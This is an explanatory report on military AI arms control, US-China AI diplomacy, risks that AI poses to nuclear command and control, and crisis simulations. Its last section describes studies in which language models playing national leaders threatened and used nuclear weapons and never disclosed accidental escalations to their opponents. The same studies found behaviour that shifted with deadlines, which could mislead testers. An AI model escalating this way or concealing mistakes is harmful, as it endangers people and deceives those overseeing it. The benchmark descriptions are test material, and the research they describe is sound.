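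Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at an American national laboratory, emphasise that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the internal parts of a model do, but their methods cannot yet prove to everyone's satisfaction that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Even good evidence would be out of date after the next software update.

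Inspection can also reveal things that states want to hide. An inspector who examined a targeting system closely enough to confirm that it complied with a treaty might also learn how to fool it. This problem exists with any weapon, and Fujimoto and Benz cite earlier work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the conflict between transparency and security. The neutron detector eased the conflict by letting inspectors check one narrow fact, but nobody has yet found a similarly narrow check for software.

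The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may therefore be a better guide than the missile treaties. It banned a whole class of weapons but set up no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret programme. Fujimoto and Benz list three reasons decades of talks have failed to add a verification system: private companies are involved as well as governments, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the research also has civilian uses. All three apply to AI. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, so a treaty might regulate systems that armies have already replaced.

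One way around the problem is to count chips. The most capable models need large amounts of computing power, which inspectors can measure more easily than what a model does. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting and monitoring the computing power used for military AI specifically, to spare civilian research. They present the link between computing power and military risk as a hypothesis that needs testing. There is reason to doubt it, because the software on a cheap attack drone needs little computing power, and a military may adapt a language model for planning after a company has trained it for civilian customers.

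Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and technology, was more hopeful in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). One of the three lessons he drew from nuclear weapons is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon, even among states able to build it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within about a decade, but today there are nine. Another lesson is that organised groups of experts can start work on arms control before governments are ready. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War did so at the Pugwash Conferences, which Fujimoto and Benz also take as a model.

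Maas also warns that complex systems whose parts interact quickly have accidents that nobody foresees, even when everyone follows the rules. The history of nuclear weapons includes many near misses of this kind. He expects the same of much military AI and concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. A state could have such an accident even if it kept its promise. It could also break the promise with little fear of discovery, because a drone looks the same whether or not a person approved its target.

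### What states have agreed so far

Most of the diplomacy on military AI has nevertheless been about human control and responsible use. The table includes three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that governments have held since 2023. None of the steps in the table places a legally binding limit on military AI.

| Date | Step | Who accepted it | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Develop and use military AI responsibly |
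| November 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | 47 states by that month, without China or Russia | Legal reviews, testing, training and oversight by senior officials |
| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | About 60 states, without China | More detailed principles, including human involvement |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement, Lima | United States and China | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
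| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China | Principles for responsible use |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Talks on risks and benefits, and a line for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump–Xi understanding, Shenzhen | United States and China | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI |
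| November 2026 | Decision on autonomous weapons, Geneva | Parties to a UN weapons convention, by consensus | Experts draft rules in 2027 and 2028 |

The REAIM summits lost the support of the United States and China over time. Both countries backed the first document, only the United States backed the second, and neither backed the third. China and Russia were not among the early supporters of the Political Declaration, an American initiative. The declaration may still improve the practices of the states that endorsed it, but it cannot restrain their rivalry with states that did not.

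The November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping was the first of its kind between their countries. It covers only the decision to fire nuclear weapons, not the AI that might help detect an attack or advise the president. It required little concession from either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. According to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*, little further cooperation followed until 2026. An earlier attempt had gone badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a May 2024 meeting on military AI in Geneva to which the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

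Talks resumed in 2026. At a summit in May, Xi and Donald Trump agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI. Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) reported that the September round would be the first official talks solely about AI since Trump returned to office, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements side by side. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

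Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, and adds that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong.

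In the latest step, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would apply to every target that a drone selects, while the second would allow fully autonomous drones in any war that a person had started. Bessent also said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. This is more plausible for the second version, because it would hardly slow either military down.

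States meeting in Geneva took a small step towards binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and on 21 November 2026 they gave a group of experts two years to draft an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so the United States and Russia could block formal treaty negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

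The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Most governments at the conference disagreed, because the people who wrote that law did not have automated targeting in mind. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but the states that object most to a binding treaty can block one again in 2028. The ban on blinding lasers shows that consensus can produce a binding rule, though few armies thought they needed those lasers to win a war.

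### Confidence-building measures

Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. As an alternative, they point to confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation, without limiting anyone's weapons. Examples include hotlines and advance notice of missile tests.

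Political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a measure of this kind for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Their International Autonomous Incidents Agreement was inspired by the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Before then, the two navies often harassed each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The 1972 agreement required captains to keep clear of one another, banned mock attacks such as aiming guns at the other side's ships, and had officers from the two navies meet every year to review complaints. Neither navy had to give up any ships, and inspectors were unnecessary because each side could see when the other's captains broke the rules.

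Autonomous vehicles make such encounters harder to manage. A captain can sense that a situation is becoming dangerous and turn away, but an uncrewed boat follows its software, and the other side may not know what the software will do. Suppose an American drone boat loses its satellite signal and heads straight for a Chinese frigate. The frigate's captain has to decide within minutes whether this is an attack. An agreement could set a minimum distance for autonomous vehicles and a standard signal for a loss of control. It could also give officers a way to report malfunctions to one another and regular meetings to explain them.

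The proposal avoids much of the verification problem because it regulates what a vehicle visibly does and lets states keep their software secret. But it would cover only military AI that physically encounters an opponent, not target recommendation or cyber operations. A state could also disguise a deliberate provocation as a malfunction. The agreement would not slow the competition, which may be why rivals could accept it. The US-China incident channel resembles the proposal's means of reporting that something has gone wrong, but so far it has no published rules of conduct.

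### Gaining a lead, threatening sabotage or accepting limits

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, made the best-known case for gaining and holding a lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, so he argues that the United States should build it first by guarding its AI secrets and building far more computing power. He also argues that safety depends on a lead, because a country two years ahead would have time to make its systems reliable, unlike one only two months ahead. With that lead, he argues, the United States could offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for not building dangerous systems. Bessent has made a simpler case, that a technological lead is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

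Hendrycks and colleagues think this strategy would fail because a crash programme would be hard to hide and would invite Chinese sabotage of the kind MAIM describes. They are equally doubtful about a voluntary pause, since armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could check that a rival had stopped. In their view, deterrence by threat of sabotage has the advantage that it does not rely on trust, because each state only has to protect its own interests. It could also lead to agreements, because a state that fears attack on its data centres has a motive to let inspectors see that the centres are harmless.

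Fujimoto and Benz argue for mutual limits on military AI. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but still found limits that both preferred to unrestrained competition. Verification was also difficult then, until scientists invented tools for it, and Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to do the same now. They suggest that each country may come to insist that its adversary keep humans in control, for fear of what the adversary's machines might do on their own. They admit that limits require cooperation from all the key parties, and that the end of New START is a bad sign.

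People who want democracies to keep a lead in AI have a moral argument as well as a strategic one. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictatorship with superintelligence could monitor everyone, replace its soldiers and police with machines that never refuse an order, and stay in power indefinitely. On this view, a democracy that slowed down for ethical reasons and then lost would have committed a much worse ethical failure than skipping some tests. People who worry about an arms race should take this argument seriously, because the army's possible refusal to shoot is one of the usual restraints on a dictator, and AI could remove it.

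*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing to build AGI has greater harms and may have smaller benefits than its supporters think. Racing raises the risk of nuclear instability and makes safety research less likely to succeed. It is also doubtful that the winner would completely dominate the losers. A superintelligence that escapes its makers' control would not protect democracy, whichever country built it. Leaders in Beijing can reason that they must race to prevent American dominance, just as American leaders can about China, so each side's fear of losing gives the other a reason to hurry.

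The moral argument is also an argument against losing, and a mutual limit would prevent a loss too if both sides kept to it. The argument is strongest against promises that nobody can check, such as a pledge not to develop a certain kind of software. It is weaker against a limit on large concentrations of chips, if inspectors can find a reliable way to count them. It has almost no force against keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, because a state that does so gives its rival very little advantage even if the rival cheats.

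## How AI could make nuclear war more or less likely

A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches covers only the last step of a long process. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces. AI could cause errors at any of these stages. Outside command and control, it could also add to the danger by making a country's missiles easier to find or a conventional war harder to follow.

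Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is, and they have little data. Michael Horowitz co-wrote the proposal for an incidents agreement and later served at the Pentagon. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), he argues that AI is too new to the nuclear field to support "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one". The debate therefore relies on theory and on incidents that involved much simpler computers.

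### Errors in early warning

American officers would have very little time to judge a nuclear warning. According to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a paper about missiles that travel partly in orbit, satellites detect the heat of a launch within about a minute, and warning teams must report by the fourth minute how confident they are that North America is under threat. Radar confirms an attack by intercontinental missiles at about the tenth minute.

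An algorithm that recognised launches sooner could give people more time to think. But there is little data on real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train it on simulations, and it might fail in situations the simulations left out. An enemy could also feed it false signals. A government that trusted the algorithm completely might employ fewer officers to check its warnings, or the officers might stop checking carefully. A false alarm could then reach a leader presented as reliable, and a leader who thinks missiles are minutes away has a reason to fire before they land.

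In 1983 the Soviet warning system, Oko, falsely indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. According to an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2018), technicians told the officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, that they could not find the missiles by radar or telescope. He also saw no sense in the United States starting a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he correctly reported a false alarm. Petrov's job was only to report attacks, so if he had reported one, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch.

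Oko did not use machine learning, but the case shows that a warning system can fail badly in service, and that a person with separate sources of information can catch the mistake. An AI system that merged satellite and radar data into a single probability might hide the disagreement that made Petrov suspicious. But one incident cannot show how often an officer would catch such an error, or whether modern AI would make more errors than Oko did.

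Horowitz replies that militaries want their systems to work. They test weapons thoroughly, and the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to its use by American forces. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Tired or badly trained people also make mistakes that algorithms could prevent. One way AI could lower nuclear risk, according to the American research organisation CNA (2023), is by giving leaders more time to decide. These are good reasons to doubt that a government would fully automate early warning, but they are less reassuring about software that only advises, because the human in the loop may suffer from automation bias.

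### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A missile submarine can guarantee retaliation only while the enemy cannot find it. AI could help find one by combining faint signals from many sensors, such as sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar that picks up surface wakes. On land, drones could follow the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. *Against racing to AGI* argues that as these weapons become easier to find, nuclear powers have to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously and move closer to hair-trigger alert. A false alarm that a confident government would have ignored then becomes much more dangerous.

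Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that AI could let the searching side win. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), he lists what a disarming attacker would have to do:

- Stop the victim from launching as soon as it detects the attack.
- Find and destroy every submarine.
- Find and destroy every mobile launcher.
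- Destroy every missile silo.
- Intercept any missiles that survive.
- Overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has prevented this. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a state that tries to shoot down missiles will go broke. If AI reduces the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender has the advantage. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which could let a state with a large lead afford huge satellite networks, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors.

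His figures do not quite support this conclusion. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, but his example needs a hundredfold cut. In the accounts of two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold, so the rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and production. But the attacker would not need to win on every item, and a rival might panic long before the system was finished.

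Nuclear submarines are extremely difficult to find. In a 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained that the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Mobile launchers are easier to see, but Horowitz points out that they may have moved by the time a weapon arrives.

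An attacker would also have to find every target at once. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten (0.95 to the power of ten). Otherwise at least one survives, and by Winter-Levy's figure it could carry as many as 200 warheads. No sane leader would attack at those odds. But a 60 per cent chance of losing its whole fleet is enough to make the defender put its other forces on alert. Better tracking could therefore cause a crisis even if it never made a disarming strike attractive.

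AI can also help countries hide their nuclear weapons. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, Iskander Rehman describes a contest between hiding nuclear weapons and finding them that began when the weapons were invented. Underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine, and AI could insert fake images into an enemy's satellite feed. Rehman expects the advantage to shift back and forth between hiders and finders. If neither country trusts its sensors, a first strike looks riskier, but the uncertainty may also encourage both to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

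The United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and 1980s, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. This did not lead to nuclear war, but the Soviet Union also had plenty of missiles on land. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least another 20 years. That forecast is sensible if countries have time to respond to each advance, but a sudden leap in AI might not give them that time.

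### Uncrewed nuclear delivery systems

Unlike a missile, which normally leaves its silo after a leader has decided to use it, an uncrewed submarine or bomber could carry a nuclear weapon on patrol for months before anyone made that decision. A government might want such a craft because it would have no crew to get tired or run out of food. But if the software failed, nobody would be on board to notice and turn back. A rival that saw the craft heading towards its coast might mistake the malfunction for an attack and fire first.

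Russia is the main example. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz notes that experts dispute how close it is to deployment, or even whether it exists. Communication is unreliable underwater, which makes autonomy especially useful there but also means a commander may be unable to recall the weapon.

Leaders' wish to keep control is a strong reason not to build uncrewed craft that carry nuclear weapons. The United States considered flying its B-21 bomber without a crew, but chose to put one on board for nuclear missions. General Robin Rand, who then led the force that would fly it, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop". Horowitz also gives an argument for uncrewed craft. A country with only a few nuclear weapons might feel safer if such craft could keep some of them at sea for months, and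 so feel less pressure to use them early.

*Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) finds similarly mixed effects for a Russian missile designed for very long flights. Launching it early in a crisis could protect it from attack and warn an enemy to back down, but the enemy could also read the launch as preparation for war. So far, most nuclear powers seem to value control more than endurance, though Russia's choices show that not all do.

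### A conventional war too fast for leaders

Rivals that automate to keep up with one another, Scharre's example of a security dilemma, could end up in what he calls an "arms race in speed". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he borrows the idea from biology, where predators and prey both evolve to run faster and neither gains. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how his country should respond if a rival's machines made decisions, "even if they're bad", faster than American officers did. If every military responds by automating, commanders may eventually be unable to follow the fighting and political leaders unable to stop it.

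In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre asked whether a chain of automated reactions could cause a "flash war", similar to the "flash crashes" in which stock prices suddenly collapse. Programs that trade in milliseconds have contributed to these crashes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on a military equivalent themselves.

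Leaders who expect to lose a conventional war within hours may fear that an enemy will kill them or cut their communications before they can decide anything. To prepare for this, they could adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands, or they could give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch. Both policies increase the danger of nuclear war because they make mistakes harder to correct.

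Fast conventional attacks could also hit nuclear forces by accident. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that a country may use the same sensors or command posts for both conventional and nuclear war, so an attack on them could look like the start of a nuclear strike. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but one war is weak evidence that another country would show the same restraint.

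The best reply is that nuclear planners already expect conventional wars to go badly. Horowitz argues that even a rapid battlefield defeat need not destroy a country's ability to deter a nuclear attack. If its submarines are safe, its leaders can take time to decide. He acknowledges that this argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems. AI greatly increased the pace of American strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, but the war is a poor test of either view because Iran had no nuclear weapons to use when it was losing.

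### Overconfidence, undertrust and the second strike

In his own theory, Horowitz tries to explain when the pessimists and the optimists would each be right. He starts from the difference between how well people think a technology works and how well it actually works.

New technologies often begin with a period of overconfidence, when enthusiasm is ahead of performance and users stop looking for errors. In 2003, for example, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friends from enemies led to deadly friendly fire. Horowitz considers this early period the most dangerous for strategic stability. A government might give an algorithm a warning task it can't do, or take risks in a crisis because it wrongly believes that AI has found all its enemy's missiles.

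Disappointment can then produce a period of undertrust, which he calls the "trust gap", when the technology has improved but people don't believe that it has. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals kept buying familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available. A nuclear power might make the same mistake by rejecting a tool that could have exposed a false alarm.

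With enough knowledge and experience, people come to trust a system as much as its performance warrants, which Horowitz calls calibration. This doesn't happen with every technology, and an accident can make people abandon a useful system. Horowitz thinks trusting a system slightly too little may even be healthy in missile warning, because it keeps officers alert. He recommends training, as does the 2023 declaration on military AI.

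Officers may find it especially hard to judge how much to trust an AI system that warns of nuclear attack. Drivers learn when to trust a navigation app because they use it every day and find out when it is wrong. Officers can learn from false alarms, but they have no experience of real nuclear attacks, so they may never know how well a system would perform during one.

The theory also predicts which countries will take the greatest risks. States that are confident in their second-strike capability have less to gain from dangerous uses of AI, so Horowitz expects them to be more careful. Three other factors matter too:

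- **Technical progress.** The worst case is a system good enough for a military to deploy but not yet reliable.
- **Type of government.** Dictators who distrust their officers may prefer machines that cannot disobey.
- **Beliefs about accidents.** People who think the world survived the Cold War mainly by luck have more reason to fear any added complexity.

### A secure state and an insecure one

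The United States is a fairly secure nuclear power. If its AI warning system reported incoming missiles but other sensors disagreed, the president could wait for better information, because American submarines would survive an attack and could still retaliate. The few minutes saved by automating the response would matter little, while a mistaken launch would be a catastrophe. This reasoning is consistent with the American promise to keep humans involved and the decision to put a crew on the B-21.

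But security does not entirely remove the temptation to automate nuclear retaliation. The United States still prepares to decide on retaliation within minutes. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want a system that would retaliate automatically in case an attack kills the country's leaders (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026).

North Korea is much less secure. It has a small arsenal, and South Korea already plans to use conventional weapons against the North's nuclear forces. If AI helped the South track missile launchers, Kim Jong Un might fear losing them all, and perhaps his own life, at the start of a war. Waiting for better information would then be dangerous for him, and he might see a system that could retaliate without his order as protection. But a false report of an attack might cause that system to start a nuclear war.

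In 2022, North Korea said that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". The wording, which Rehman quotes, does not make clear whether a machine or an officer would give the order. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation, but he does not claim that either has built an automated system.

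The Soviet Union also feared losing its leaders and built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to most accounts, Perimeter would detect signs of a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers and send up rockets to transmit the order. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed, though Russia has reportedly kept it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a precedent for automating launch decisions, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe a system that left a person in charge at the end. If they are right, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but not the decision to launch.

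Perimeter, which also used no AI, shows that a nuclear power can consider some automation safer than none. The same government might still not have trusted a machine with the decision to go to war.

Russia is also a difficult case for Horowitz's theory. It has a large and varied nuclear force, which should make it confident, yet it has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons than any other country. Horowitz explains this by Russia's weakness in conventional war, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier. That is plausible, but researchers need to measure a state's confidence separately from its use of automation, or they could explain any risky choice by saying the state must have felt insecure.

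### Whether people would still start the war

Peter W. Singer, a writer on military technology, thinks the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic dangers. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that political leaders are too sure of their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives, and that dictators would be even less willing. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions. He also argues that militaries have less need for AI in nuclear war, because most of the targets are large and chosen in advance.

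Singer's account of leaders is convincing when they are alive and able to communicate. A system like Perimeter doesn't reduce their control, because it acts only when they are dead or unable to communicate. Leaders might also want to give up some control to make a threat more believable, a possibility Schwartz and Horowitz explored in a survey experiment with British politicians and members of the public.

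His larger argument is that AI could make people more likely to choose war. He describes three ways this could happen:

- **Arms racing.** China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. Singer doubts that any leader would feel safe with only 16 per cent of a rival's AI capability, so each side may keep racing and feel less secure.
- **Miscalculation.** During the Cold War, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. Estimates of a rival's AI could be just as wrong, and deepfakes have already fooled leaders of nuclear powers.
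- **Machine speed.** Missiles that glide and manoeuvre with the help of AI can avoid sensors until late in their flight. Singer says they could reduce the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

His estimate of the lost time may be too high, since satellites can still detect the heat of a rocket booster at launch. The argument about miscalculation is stronger, because it does not depend on AI working well. A leader who believes that a rival's AI can find his submarines has a reason to put his forces on alert, even if it cannot.

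The Pentagon's current priorities give Singer some support. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Michael Depp revisit their earlier work. They find that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the Pentagon is still adding AI to the cyber defences of nuclear command and control. They also see modest progress towards agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, including the Biden–Xi statement.

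AI used in intelligence and planning can also influence nuclear decisions. Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, gives an example in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). A language model might introduce an error into an ordinary intelligence report, which analysts then use in a briefing on a nuclear crisis. The president could rely on the error without knowing that AI was involved. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

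It is hard to tell from outside how far governments have gone in adding AI to nuclear command systems. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear power intended to put AI directly into these systems, though in the same article he quoted the head of US Strategic Command, who said it would use AI to "enable and accelerate" decisions. A year later Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems, but he did not name any of the systems. Shanahan and Kimball may mean different things by nuclear command systems, or the plans may have changed.

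Schwartz and Horowitz think strengthening second-strike forces is the surest way to reduce the temptation to automate. But new submarines and missiles could make the security dilemma worse.

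## Crisis simulations with experts and language models

Researchers simulate nuclear crises because real ones are too rare and too secret for them to study how AI affects them. In some simulations, language models play the leaders of rival states. In others, human experts play the leaders, or members of the public decide whether to take a machine's advice. These studies supply some of the data that theories about AI and nuclear war lack, but the rules of each simulation strongly influence the results.

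### Three models in a nuclear crisis

The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The crises ranged from a contest over mineral deposits to a feared nuclear first strike. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could last up to 40.

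On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from a ladder of 30 options. The models saw a description of each option but not the number assigned to it. Complete surrender was –95, a return to pre-crisis positions was 0 and all-out conventional war was 100. The nuclear options began at 125, with an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. A tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450, a threat to destroy major cities was 850, and strategic nuclear war, an attack on the enemy's capital and population, was 1,000.

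The table converts Payne's percentages into numbers of games. Each model has 14 results, because both sides count when it plays itself.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or above) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

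The second row probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy cities is numbered higher than a tactical strike, so it seems to count as crossing the tactical threshold even if the model never fired anything. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

The game also simulated accidents: whenever a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with an option one to three steps higher. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning (950), and in the other a campaign of several tactical strikes (725), three steps below strategic nuclear war. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which players were told that the side that struck first would probably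 survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games and may also have caused some of the moves to tactical nuclear use, since a nuclear threat is only one step below a tactical strike.

Only the model that had the accident knew about it. The prompts suggested that it could tell its opponent, but no model did, and opponents took the escalation as deliberate. The new incident channel between the United States and China would face the same difficulty, because it can help only if one government admits a malfunction and the other believes it.

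Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior sharply. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. A tester who saw only the open-ended games would have thought it very restrained. However, the deadline scenarios also described graver dangers, such as the overthrow of the government, so the deadline may not have been the only cause of the change.

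None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the scoring makes it less puzzling. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a bigger gap between the two actions meant a bigger gain. A lead of five points won the game. The models could see the score, so they had good reason to think that a concession would lose. The results are good evidence that these models will threaten and use nuclear weapons when the rules reward it, but much weaker evidence about a crisis in which both sides could gain from a compromise.

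### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asks models for single decisions. This avoids a problem with long games, where it is hard to separate a model's tendencies from the course of one particular crisis. A team from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI released the benchmark in August. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving 380,560 answers.

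In the escalation scenarios, each model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states. It could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

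These numbers look far lower than Payne's, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the difference arises because a small chance on each turn adds up over a game. His games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28 per cent of such games, if the turns were independent. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 64 per cent of his games. The deadlines, the scoring, the accidents and the counting of threats could explain the rest of the difference.

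The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials asking the same question could therefore get very different advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

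The answers also depended on the country. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear policies and the answers seemed to reflect them. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. This significantly increased nuclear recommendations for three models, by about 4 to 8 percentage points.

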